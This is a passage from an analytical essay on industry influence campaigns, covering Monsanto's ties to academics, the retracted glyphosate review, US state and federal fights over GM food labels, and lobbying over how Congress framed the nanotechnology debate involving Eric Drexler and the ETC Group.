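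Folta was one of several academics Monsanto recruited. The company gave Bruce Chassy, a retired University of Illinois professor, a grant of undisclosed size for outreach. Chassy was also campaigning against a US Environmental Protection Agency plan to tighten rules on pesticides in insect-resistant seeds, and an industry lobbyist helped him get a meeting with the agency. The agency dropped the plan. Chassy said he had begun opposing it before Monsanto pressed him. Monsanto also recruited professors from Harvard, Cornell and three other universities to write articles for the Genetic Literacy Project, according to a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The articles did not mention the company. The project replied that they did not need to, because Monsanto had neither paid the professors nor edited their work.

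### The requests for scientists' emails

Most of these details became public because U.S. Right to Know requested professors' correspondence under public records laws. Common Dreams (2015) described the group as "funded almost entirely" by the Organic Consumers Association, which campaigns against GM food. Lipton then requested some of the same documents for the Times, along with the emails of academics with ties to the organic industry.

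According to *GM-crop opponents expand probe into ties between scientists and industry* (Kloor, 2015), the group had sought the records of 40 researchers at public universities by August 2015. One was Michelle McGuire, a nutrition scientist at Washington State University. The group wanted her correspondence with, or about, 36 organizations and companies. McGuire, who had done a study with Monsanto's assistance, protested that she studied milk and lactation.

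Three former presidents of the American Association for the Advancement of Science attacked the requests in The Guardian. Ruskin (2015) replied for the group, in *Who's behind the attacks on US Right to Know?*, that the three had not disclosed their own financial ties. That may have been a fair criticism of their article, but it did not address whether asking for 40 people's correspondence was proportionate. The NESS (2015) argued that the activists could not lose, since they could publicize any conflict they found and treat any objection as a cover-up.

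Climate scientists had made similar complaints when their opponents asked for their emails. In February 2015 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, warned that records laws were becoming a weapon against researchers "whose work threatens private interests", according to Physics Today's *Public access to scientists' email increasingly politicized* (2015). Folta's work helped private interests, so the warning did not quite apply to him. A fair rule would have to treat both kinds of researcher equally. The requests uncovered payments and drafts that the public had reason to know about, but they also covered people like McGuire.

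Opponents called for Folta's university to fire him, and the university donated the value of the grant to a food bank. Folta sued the Times for defamation in 2017, and a federal judge ruled against him in 2019.

### The glyphosate review

Monsanto sold many of its GM seeds for use with the weedkiller glyphosate, so doubts about glyphosate also threatened seed sales. In 2000 the journal Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology published a review by three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate product, posed no health risk to humans under expected conditions of use. The review became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate.

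In 2017 a lawsuit by people who blamed Roundup for their cancers made Monsanto's internal emails public. The most damaging email dated from February 2015, when the company expected the World Health Organization's cancer agency to find against glyphosate and was planning papers in response. In it William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist, suggested keeping costs down by having the company write the papers while outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak." He added that Monsanto had handled a review in 2000 the same way. *Roundup litigation discovery documents* (Krimsky and Gillam, 2018) gives the email's text and court reference.

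Heydens was recalling events 15 years earlier, but he was in a position to know, because the review's acknowledgments listed him among the Monsanto staff who had helped. Those acknowledgments, which credited Monsanto scientists with "significant contributions", are the best point in the company's favour. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that the staff's work did not amount to authorship. Williams's employer, New York Medical College, investigated in 2017 and reported no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting. Still, a reader of the acknowledgments would have assumed that Monsanto supplied data and advice and that the three named scientists wrote the paper.

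The journal retracted the review in November 2025. Its co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, cited Monsanto employees' apparent role as unnamed co-writers and the authors' reliance on the company's unpublished studies when others existed, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Van den Berg said nobody had complained to him until July 2025, when two academics, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, asked for the retraction. But critics had written to the publisher, Elsevier, as early as 2002 about conflicts of interest at the journal, and specifically about Monsanto, AFP reported in *Ghostwriters, polo shirts, and the fall of a landmark pesticide study* (2025).

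Many toxicologists thought the retraction was wrong. In July 2026, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, by Borgert, Abdollahi and 64 colleagues, called on the journal to reverse it. They argued that van den Berg had identified no scientific error, and that Monsanto could not have shared the missing studies because they belonged to its competitors. Later reviewers who saw those studies reached similar conclusions. The European Food Safety Authority had decided in 2017 that even if the review had been ghostwritten, its own assessment would not have changed.

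These are good reasons to think the retraction leaves the case for glyphosate's safety largely unchanged. They are a weaker defence of how Monsanto produced the paper. Christopher Borgert, who organized the 66 and has consulted for Monsanto and Bayer, conceded in Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026) that if Heydens's description was accurate, the Monsanto staff "probably should have been authors."

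One of the later reviews that the group relies on has a similar problem. The toxicologist Helmut Greim, one of the 66, led that review in 2015. David Saltmiras, a Monsanto toxicologist, wrote in an internal memo that he "ghost wrote" it. Bayer calls the accusation absurd because Saltmiras was a named co-author. The publisher is now investigating the paper along with a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote the 2013 review. But according to SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026), an internal EPA memo described an influential 2013 glyphosate paper, apparently the same one, as ghostwritten by Monsanto, and the agency kept relying on it for nearly a decade.

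The critics also have interests. Carey Gillam worked for U.S. Right to Know when she and Sheldon Krimsky published the emails. Kaurov and Oreskes's research was funded by the Rockefeller Family Fund, which Borgert's group links to litigation campaigns against industry. A third academic who pressed for the newer investigations has testified for people suing over Roundup. However, the emails are court records that anyone can read.

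Official bodies disagree on the separate question of whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while the EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer. They differ partly because the cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators assess whether it is likely to at the doses people encounter. The EPA is now reassessing glyphosate. In *Tell the EPA to Ban Glyphosate Now* (2026), the Organic Consumers Association used the retraction to urge its supporters to send comments to the EPA before a November deadline.

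### Why sponsors borrow credibility, and what it costs scientists

Most people cannot assess a toxicology study themselves, so they consider who is describing it and what that person stands to gain. They give a claim of safety more weight when it comes from a state university professor, who seems to have nothing to gain from it, than when it comes from a company scientist, who does. When an ally suggested television spots with "mommy farmers", Monsanto's lobbyist Lisa Drake replied that the company had already tried farming mothers and that they polled worse than a "credible third party scientist".

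The organic industry had come to the same conclusion. Charles Benbrook, who argued that GM crops had increased herbicide use, had been chief scientist at a centre funded by organic food companies. He told Lipton he moved to Washington State University because "people were just not listening". Many of the same companies paid for his work there, and an organic industry group sent him to Washington, D.C., at least twice to lobby. Lipton noted that the organic side spent a tiny fraction of what the biotechnology companies did.

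Campaigns can borrow credibility from professors only while most professors really are independent. Once the public learns that some had undisclosed help, it cannot easily tell which ones, and the rest lose standing too. After a Scottish newspaper had to pay damages over a letter that libelled Greenpeace, the plant biologist Anthony Trewavas was named in the High Court as the letter's author. He said he had only passed on something Andura Smetacek wrote, according to a letter from The Ecologist magazine in The Guardian's *Environment in a spin* (2002). Trewavas had put his reputation behind a correspondent who probably did not exist.

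Krimsky and Gillam report that Monsanto staff also organized letters demanding the retraction of Gilles-Éric Séralini's rat study while trying to hide the company's role, and that the journal's editor had signed a consulting agreement with Monsanto at $400 an hour. Retraction Watch's *Unearthed emails* (2017) reports that at least four of the study's critics had close ties to the company, but that many other scientists criticized it too. The study was weak, but Monsanto's secrecy let Séralini's supporters attribute the retraction to the company, and scientists who had objected independently had trouble showing that they were not part of its campaign.

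In remarks that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted, Michael Halpern of the Union of Concerned Scientists recommended that scientists disclose their funding, and added that private money is not always tainted. For Folta, that would have meant telling the Hawaii hearing who had paid for his flight. His sponsors had less reason to want that disclosure, because much of his usefulness to them came from his apparent independence.

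## The fight over labels on GM food in the United States

In the United States, critics turned the objection about consent into a demand for labels. Federal regulators would not require them on most GM food, so critics took the demand to the states. Citizens used ballot initiatives to put proposed labelling laws to a vote in California in 2012 and Washington in 2013, and Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law in 2014. Food and biotechnology companies fought all three measures, and when they could not stop Vermont's law, they asked Congress to override it.

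### California's Proposition 37

Proposition 37 would have required labels on most food made with GM ingredients and stopped companies from marketing it as "natural". More than 60% of Californians supported the measure in early polls, according to The Lab World Group's *Bid to Label Biotech Crops Is Defeated in California*, but support collapsed in the month before the vote, while the opponents' advertisements were running.

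Opponents of Proposition 37 raised $45.6 million, about five times the supporters' $8.9 million, according to PotatoPro's *No GM food labeling California Proposition 37 voted down* (2012). Monsanto gave $8.1 million and DuPont $5.4 million. Their ten largest donors also included PepsiCo, Kraft, Coca-Cola and the Grocery Manufacturers Association (GMA), the food companies' trade group. Some supporters also had a commercial interest. Organic food companies contributed, and the business of Joseph Mercola, an osteopath who sold dietary supplements online, gave more than $1 million.

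The "No" campaign emphasized the exemptions. PBS SoCal's *Prop 37, Measure to Label GMO Foods, Loses* noted that milk would not have needed a label, nor would beef from cattle fed GM grain. Opponents said it made no sense to label dog food containing meat but not a steak. The exemptions were less arbitrary than they sounded, since EU law also exempts milk and meat from animals raised on GM feed.

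The campaign's other main argument was that the measure could add up to $400 a year to a family's grocery bill. Consultants hired by the campaign produced this figure by assuming that manufacturers would switch to more expensive ingredients to avoid the label. In 2014 the consultancy ECONorthwest, working for the publisher of Consumer Reports, which supported labelling, estimated the cost at $2.30 per person a year. It assumed that companies would simply print the label. Most of the difference between the estimates came from these assumptions about what companies would do, which depended on how companies expected shoppers to react.

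The campaign also used Stanford University's name to gain credibility. One television advertisement presented Henry Miller, a former federal drug regulator, as a Stanford doctor. Miller worked at the Hoover Institution, a think tank on the Stanford campus. Stanford, which took no position on the measure, objected, and the campaign changed the advertisement.

On election night the measure was losing by 53% to 47%, and many accounts still give that result. The final margin was narrower, 51.4% to 48.6%, according to the ballot archive of the law school UC Law SF (2012). Stacy Malkan, an organizer for the "Yes" side, blamed the loss on a lack of money for television advertising. "We couldn't get up on the air," she said in WGBH's *California rejects labeling of genetically modified food* (2012). The timing of the fall in the polls fits that explanation, although support for ballot measures often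 drops once voters hear any case against them. The result was so close that the advertisements could have decided it by changing only a few voters' minds. Malkan and the campaign's manager, Gary Ruskin, later founded U.S. Right to Know, the group that requested professors' emails.

### Washington's hidden donors

Some of the donors to the winning campaign in California lost goodwill among shoppers. The Cornucopia Institute's *Monsanto Throws GMO Victory Party in California* (2012) reports that shoppers flooded the phone lines and Facebook pages of brands such as Kashi, Silk and Cascadian Farm when they learned that the parent companies were paying to defeat the measure. The institute, which campaigns for organic farming, had published a scorecard showing which side each brand gave to.

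A similar measure, Initiative 522, went before Washington's voters a year later, and GMA looked for a way to oppose it without publicly identifying its members. According to Chief Justice González (2022) in *State of Washington v. Grocery Manufacturers Association*, GMA created an account called "Defense of Brands", raised more than $14 million to oppose labelling, and gave $11 million from the account to the "No on 522" campaign under its own name. GMA staff had explained that this would "provide anonymity and eliminate state filing requirements for contributing members."

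Opponents of Washington State's labeling initiative raised $22 million, a state record for one side of an initiative, and half of it came from the Grocery Manufacturers Association (GMA), according to Agri-Pulse's *Washington GM labeling initiative could be headed for defeat*. State law required a group raising money for such a campaign to register and name its contributors, and GMA had done neither. The state's attorney general, Bob Ferguson, sued in October 2013. GMA then registered "under duress", 224 days late, and the names of the contributing companies became public shortly before the election.

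In early September, 66% of voters supported Initiative 522 and 21% opposed it, according to Ballotpedia's *2013 ballot measures* (2013). It lost by 51.1% to 48.9%, a margin of about 38,000 votes out of 1.75 million, according to the official count in the Washington Secretary of State's *Initiative to the Legislature 522 Concerns labeling of genetically-engineered foods* (2013). Earlier disclosure might have changed such a close result, but nobody can show that it would have.

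The trial judge did not believe GMA executives who testified that they had thought the arrangement was legal. She set a penalty of $6 million and tripled it because the violation was intentional. GMA argued for $622,800 at most. It said voters had suffered little harm because they knew the money came from the grocery industry, according to Legal Newsline's *Consumer Brands Association fails in appeal of $18M Wash. penalty*. The Institute for Free Speech, which supported GMA in court, said GMA had promptly filed its paperwork and disclosed everything once the state demanded it. But González noted that GMA still had not filed all the required reports by the time of trial.

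GMA had a stronger argument about harm. It was not a front group, since voters could see from its name that food manufacturers opposed the measure. But it hid which manufacturers they were, and shoppers in California had used that kind of information to complain to particular brands.

The Washington Supreme Court upheld the $18 million penalty in January 2022 by five votes to four. GMA, by then renamed the Consumer Brands Association, said it would ask the US Supreme Court to review the penalty and much of the state's disclosure law. In March it dropped the appeal and settled for $9 million, a third of which went to two hunger charities, according to *Campaign finance penalty believed to be largest in U.S. history*, from the Washington State Attorney General's Office. It also apologized to the state's voters. But the settlement came more than eight years after the labeling vote and cost GMA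 less than it had given to the "No" campaign.

### Vermont and the turn to Congress

Vermont has no statewide ballot initiatives, so the companies could not outspend their critics in an election there. In the spring of 2014, the legislature passed a law requiring a plain statement on packages of GM food from 1 July 2016. Connecticut and Maine had also passed labelling laws, but these would take effect only if enough nearby states did the same. GMA and other trade groups sued Vermont, and in April 2015 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

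Only about one American in 500 lives in Vermont, but national food companies cannot easily package products separately for one state. In March 2016 General Mills announced that it would label its products nationwide, because labelling them only for Vermont would cost too much. Campbell Soup had broken with GMA in January and endorsed mandatory federal labels.

Trade groups told Congress that a "patchwork" of state laws would confuse shoppers and raise prices. The concern had some basis, since legislators in 25 states introduced 70 labelling bills in 2016, and each state could have chosen its own wording and exemptions. But Vermont's was the only state law that ever took effect, and General Mills had shown that a company could comply with it by using one label everywhere.

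The patchwork argument supports a single national rule, but either a strict federal label or a ban on state labels would have ended the patchwork. The industry first sought a ban. In July 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have overridden state laws and left labelling voluntary. Critics called it the DARK Act, for "Deny Americans the Right to Know". A similar bill fell short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate in March 2016.

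As Vermont's deadline approached, Senators Pat Roberts, a Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, agreed on a compromise that made disclosure mandatory but let companies choose how to disclose. President Obama signed it on 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law had taken effect. The patchwork argument helped win votes from both parties for preemption, but the industry could not get enough votes without accepting a mandatory rule. The effect of the lobbying is hard to judge, since many senators represented farmers who grew GM crops and might have voted the same way without it. AI companies later used the patchwork argument against state AI laws.

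### What the federal standard requires

The law requires manufacturers to disclose "bioengineered" food with their choice of text, a symbol or a digital link such as a QR code. The definition covers food that contains genetic material modified in a laboratory in a way that conventional breeding or nature could not produce. Restaurants and very small manufacturers are exempt, and meat or milk needs no label merely because the animal ate GM feed. The industry's national law kept an exemption that its campaign had mocked in California. States may not require any label that differs from the federal one.

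The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) wrote the detailed rules in 2018, and they became fully mandatory in 2022. The rules excluded food so refined that tests could no longer detect modified genetic material, such as sugar from GM beets and many cooking oils. This left out an estimated 70% to 80% of GM foods, according to *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028* (Inklebarger, 2026).

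Sugar from GM beets is the same substance as sugar from other beets, so the exclusion makes sense if a label is supposed to describe what is in the package. It makes much less sense for shoppers who object to patented seeds or herbicide use, because they want to know how the crop was grown.

QR codes caused a separate dispute. Congress had ordered a study of whether shoppers could use them, and USDA concluded from it that the codes did not give adequate access "under ordinary shopping conditions at this time". USDA kept the codes, reasoning that the law gave it no power to remove them, and let manufacturers offer the information by text message as another option.

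The Center for Food Safety, a group critical of GM crops, sued USDA over its labelling rules in 2020 with several food retailers and other organizations. Sugar beet growers, beet sugar producers and the American Farm Bureau Federation joined the defence. In October 2025 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled mostly for the plaintiffs in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*. It held that USDA had confused a failure to detect modified genetic material with its absence, when a food can contain material that a particular test misses. The court also ordered an end to the existing rules allowing QR codes and text messages, but let USDA keep the word "bioengineered", which the plaintiffs considered less familiar than "GMO".

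On 3 August 2026 a district court gave USDA until 1 January 2028 to rewrite the rules. The court decisions do not guarantee that roughly 80% of American food products will then carry a label, the prediction in Inklebarger's headline. The Ninth Circuit refused to order labels on all highly refined food, because the law lets USDA decide how much bioengineered material a food must contain before it needs a label. USDA could therefore set a threshold that excludes sugar and oil again. According to Begley (2026), in *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape*, the government told the district court that it had made a minor error and "could adopt the same rule on remand". The law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2026) reported that USDA planned to publish a proposal in August 2026.

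### Did labels frighten shoppers?

The industry had predicted that shoppers would read the labels as warnings, and Vermont made it possible to test this with real labels. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared three surveys from before the labels appeared with two from afterwards, using 7,871 responses from Vermont and the rest of the country. Jayson Lusk, an agricultural economist, had himself worried that labels would increase aversion to GM food.

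The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Vermont over the same period, so that the effects of national events affecting everyone cancel out. On a five-point scale, where five meant most opposed, Vermont's average fell from 3.85 to 3.62, while the national average rose slightly, from 3.23 to 3.27. Opposition in Vermont therefore fell by about 0.28 points relative to the rest of the country.

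The published headline figure, a 19% fall in opposition, came from a model with separate trends for Vermont and the rest of the country. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels arrived. The model projected that the rise would have continued without them, which increased the estimated effect to 0.59 points.

That assumption is doubtful. Average opposition in Vermont jumped to 4.01 in March 2016, when the Senate was voting on whether to override the state's law, and some of the later fall may simply have been a return from an unusual peak. Leaving out the March 2016 surveys cuts the simple estimate roughly in half, to 0.15 points. By March 2017 opposition in Vermont was 3.72, almost the same as three years earlier.

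The survey questions also differed. Vermonters said by phone whether they supported GM ingredients in the food supply, while people elsewhere said online how concerned they were about GM food as a health hazard. The method corrects for a constant difference between answers to the two questions, but not for one that changes over time. Vermont could enforce its law for only about four weeks, although labelled packages stayed on shelves for months.

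The study is therefore weak evidence that labels reassured people, but better evidence that they did not cause alarm, since opposition did not rise in any of its models. It measured opinions, not purchases. Lusk suggested to Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, that shoppers who saw the label on a brand they trusted might decide the ingredients were acceptable. If so, the companies had spent tens of millions of dollars trying to prevent labels that would have done them little harm, and activists who hoped labels would drive GM ingredients off the shelves were also mistaken.

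### What the companies gained and conceded

The companies accepted that the government could require them to tell shoppers about genetic engineering, a requirement they had resisted since the 1990s. In return they got a weaker rule than Vermont's, which used the less familiar word "bioengineered" and, until the courts intervened, let them put the information behind a scannable code. They also gained time, since the federal standard became mandatory almost ten years after Californians voted on Proposition 37, and refined foods will not need labels before 2028 at the earliest.

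The plaintiffs in the Ninth Circuit case got USDA's exclusion of refined foods overturned, but the part of the compromise that preempts state labeling laws still stands. If USDA sets a threshold that leaves out beet sugar and soybean oil, Vermont still cannot bring back the label it required in July 2016.

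## Nanotechnology promoters against Eric Drexler and the ETC Group

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices on the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Familiar substances can behave differently at this scale. Carbon nanotubes, for example, are much lighter than steel and many times stronger. By the early 2000s manufacturers were using nanoscale ingredients in sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers, and the US government was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research.

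Promoters of nanotechnology feared it would be treated as GM food had been in Europe. In *'This will be like no other debate'*, Derek Burke (2003) told nanotechnology researchers to organize at once. He had chaired the British government's advisory committee on novel foods and spent six years defending GM crops in public. He advised the researchers to form a rebuttal group that could answer any accusation within 48 hours, collect honest stories about benefits to consumers, and avoid the hype that had hurt biotechnology in the 1980s.

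American promoters had already organized, but they spent much of their effort on a man who expected far more from nanotechnology than they did.

### Drexler, assemblers and grey goo

Eric Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used it for his proposal to build things with "molecular assemblers", machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where the designer wanted. A factory of these machines could build almost any object, including another factory, with atomic precision and very little waste. When other people began using "nanotechnology" for ordinary materials science, he renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing".

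The same book described the dangers of machines that can build copies of themselves from whatever matter is nearby. Their number would keep doubling until the raw material ran out. In the "grey goo" scenario, runaway machines consume much of life on Earth. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, described the threat in Wired magazine in 2000. In 2002 Michael Crichton built his novel *Prey* around swarms of killer nanomachines.

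Drexler was not a typical "technology critic", because he wanted more research into molecular manufacturing. He and Christine Peterson had founded the Foresight Institute in California to prepare society for it. But he also wanted governments to examine the dangers in public, and companies selling nanotechnology products such as trousers did not want customers to associate the technology with killer robots.

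### The promoters

The NanoBusiness Alliance, which called itself the field's first trade group, opened in October 2001. Its co-founder and executive director, Mark Modzelewski, was a technology consultant who had worked in the Clinton administration. Investors helped to organize it. Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital sat on the advisory board, and Steve Jurvetson of the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson chaired it. *New NanoBusiness Alliance to focus on the here and now* (Karoub, 2001) quotes Modzelewski as promising no "sexy visions of robots running wild in your bloodstream". He wanted the public to notice products that already existed.

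The federal government also promoted nanotechnology. Its National Nanotechnology Initiative, led by the engineer Mihail Roco, coordinated research at several agencies, and the president's budget for 2004 gave it $849 million. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who worked on nanotubes, had campaigned for such a programme. He had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules.

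These promoters had an awkward relationship with Drexler's ideas, which helped them raise money. Adam Keiper argued in The New Atlantis that politicians thought they were paying for Drexler's revolution and would never have spent billions on better trousers. He quoted Michael Burgess, a Texas congressman, who told the House that the world was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication." Keiper sympathized with Drexler, however, and most members of Congress talked about jobs and competition with Japan. But the promoters' own forecasts, such as the National Science Foundation's prediction of a $1 trillion annual market by 2015, were also hard to reconcile with a modest branch of materials science.

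### How Congress changed the study

In 2003 both houses of Congress were working on bills to expand the federal programme. The House version, U.S. Congress' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), would have ordered the National Academy of Sciences to study molecular manufacturing within three years. The reviewers would identify the main scientific obstacles and seek a consensus on whether it was feasible. If they thought it was, they would also estimate when it might become commercial and recommend a research agenda. The House passed the bill 405 to 19, according to AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003).

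President Bush signed a different text, U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), on 3 December. The table compares the two.

| Subject | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | "Molecular manufacturing": obstacles, feasibility, timetable and research agenda | "Molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices; no mention of obstacles, timetable or agenda |
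| Safety study | Standards for "safe nanotechnology", within six years | Standards for "responsible development", as part of the first review, due in June 2005 |
| Self-replicating machines and their release into nature | Part of the safety study | Part of the safety study |
| Spread of molecular manufacturing | Part of the safety study | Omitted |
| Human and artificial intelligence | "Human brain extenders" and AI | "Enhancement of human intelligence" and AI |

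In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into an ordered structure, as they do in a soap bubble, without a machine to place them. Chemists had been using self-assembly for years. Glenn Harlan Reynolds, a University of Tennessee law professor who supported Drexler, compared the new study to asking whether integrated circuits were possible. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003) includes his comment along with many others.

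The Alliance had asked for the change. Its executive vice president, Nathan Tinker, told the journalist Howard Lovy that the group's leaders had gone to Senator John McCain's staff in the autumn of 2003 and objected to the feasibility study. They said the government should concentrate on technologies with a market in the next 15 years or so. Tinker also thought the study would waste about $5 million on collecting Drexler's writings and Foresight conference proceedings, Lovy reported in Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004).

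Cost was probably not the main objection. In 2002 Modzelewski had praised an earlier bill that offered $5 million a year for a centre on the ethical and social effects of nanotechnology, according to Foresight Institute's *Senate Bill to fund ethical, social nanotech studies*. The Alliance was willing to have the government study the consequences of nanotechnology, as long as the studies were about the kind of nanotechnology its members sold.

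Modzelewski was blunter than Tinker. Asked about the new wording, he said that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", according to Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*. He conceded that reviewers might look into some aspects of molecular manufacturing, but added, "knowing the parties influencing the study, I doubt it." He also mocked the "bloggers, Drexlerians, pseudo-pundits" who imagined that "some devious cabal" had removed the clause. Tinker's account confirms their main point, although the Alliance discussed its lobbying openly with a reporter. It does not prove that McCain's staff changed the text because the Alliance asked, since Smalley and other prominent scientists also thought molecular manufacturing was a worthless idea.

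Drexler's supporters overstated the change in one respect. The Foresight Institute quoted a journalist who thought a clever drafter had replaced "replication" with "assembly" to shut Drexler out. But the final act still required advice on self-replicating machines and their release into nature. Congress had dropped the question of whether anyone could build the machines, but still asked how to handle them safely.

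### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Two days before Bush signed the act, the magazine Chemical & Engineering News published *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), which contains four letters between the two men and an introduction by Baum. Smalley wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had first interested him in nanotechnology. A decade later he was arguing that assemblers were physically impossible.

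His argument, published in Scientific American in 2001, concerned a machine that would pick up atoms one at a time with tiny fingers. A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, so the machine would need many fingers to control them all. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off.

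Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours during the reaction. Enzymes and ribosomes in living cells already guide reactions without holding each atom separately.

Smalley wrote that assemblers that worked like enzymes would need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. Without water, he argued, they would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered. Drexler answered that he was describing a factory, not a cell. Conveyors would bring molecules together in a fixed position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions because the wrong molecules would never meet.

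Smalley made his best technical point in his last letter, where he wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one the builder wants. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "a very, very short list." Drexler could point to theoretical calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, but neither man had an experiment that settled how long the list was.

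Drexler had the better of the first exchange, because the "fat fingers" objection did not apply to his proposed machines, which had no fingers. Smalley's reading was understandable, though, because *Engines of Creation* had promised that assemblers would place atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement. Drexler also had the burden of proving which reactions would work, and he could not fully do so with calculations. He asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review, a provision Congress had just removed from the bill.

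Smalley ended by appealing to his readers' feelings. He had recently read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. The children's fear, though real, had no bearing on whether such robots were chemically possible. Each man had a stake in being believed, because Smalley worried that talk of danger would weaken public support for nanotechnology research, and Drexler wanted the government to fund a large engineering programme.

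### Modzelewski leaves and the reviewers report

In January and February 2004 Modzelewski sent Reynolds a series of insulting emails, which Reynolds published. One compared Reynolds's arguments to "a wino's claims on skid row that bugs are crawling under his skin." According to Foresight Institute's *New beginnings in nanotechnology policy*, Modzelewski resigned in May, and several people told The New Atlantis that his public remarks had annoyed the Alliance's member companies and led to his removal. His successor was Sean Murdock, who had run a nanotechnology business group in Illinois and spoke more gently about the technology's wider effects.

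Drexler's allies had also made enemies. One of Lovy's sources told him that public attacks by the Foresight Institute and similar groups made business leaders less willing to invite those groups to meetings, because the leaders feared that their words would be used against them.

In June 2004 Drexler himself tried to end the fear of grey goo. In a paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group that studied the policy problems of molecular manufacturing, he explained that a nanofactory could be as immobile as a desktop printer. Nobody would need to build a machine that roamed about and fed on its surroundings. Drexler and Phoenix wanted people to worry about weapons and economic disruption instead. Grey goo had made Drexler's warnings famous but also easy to dismiss as science fiction, a charge that promoters of other technologies have used too.

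The National Research Council, the academy's research arm, carried out the review Congress had ordered. The council's *Statement of Task* came from the act, so the committee had to consider self-assembly. But the members also invited supporters of molecular manufacturing to make their case. David Berube, a professor at the University of South Carolina who attended, thought the supporters had "presented a very strong case", according to the Foresight Institute's *NAS review of molecular manufacturing*.

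In 2006 the committee reported that self-assembly could make simple materials and devices but probably could not make complicated ones in large quantities. It said that scientists could do theoretical calculations about Drexler's approach but could not yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such a system. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The committee endorsed neither Smalley's claim that molecular manufacturing was impossible nor Drexler's view that the government should pursue it as an engineering goal.

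The Alliance had therefore changed the law's wording but had not kept the subject out of the review. It is less clear whether a fuller study would have brought Drexler's supporters any money. They blamed the promoters for years, but IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* doubted that money was the real obstacle. The experiments were very difficult, and no laboratory has built an assembler since.

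### The ETC Group's call for a moratorium

The ETC Group, a Canadian organization, objected to nanotechnology for different reasons. It had seven employees and a yearly budget of about $525,000, mostly from donors such as the Rockefeller Foundation, according to the Taipei Times (2003), which reprinted a New York Times report. Its director, Pat Mooney, had dropped out of high school and had no training in nanotechnology. But in the 1990s, under an earlier name, the group had campaigned against GM plants with sterile seeds, which it called "terminator" seeds. Monsanto gave up its plans to sell them.

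In July 2002 the ETC Group (2002) asked heads of state to declare a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. In January 2003 its 80-page report *The Big Down* (2003) repeated the demand and complained that a very powerful technology was developing in "an almost-total political and regulatory vacuum". The report also called for a halt to all research on molecular manufacturing, according to Semiconductor Digest (2003). Mooney said the moratorium could be short if scientists agreed on safety rules. He cared more about a new international convention under which governments would evaluate emerging technologies before they spread.

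Many reporters described the proposal as a halt to all nanotechnology research. ETC's own descriptions varied. By July 2004, it was saying in its news release *Nanotech* (2004) that it had sought a halt to the use of synthetic nanoparticles in laboratories as well as in new products. Such a halt would also have stopped scientists from testing whether the particles were toxic. Mooney answered "It gets people's attention" when Peterson once asked him why he had called for a moratorium.

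ETC's arguments were uneven. Mooney was less worried about grey goo than about "green goo", engineered organisms that multiplied out of control. At a meeting ETC organized in Brussels in June 2003, one activist argued that somebody might build potatoes from nanorobots and threaten traditional farming. But the group also asked what happens when workers or consumers inhale manufactured nanoparticles, which few toxicologists had studied.

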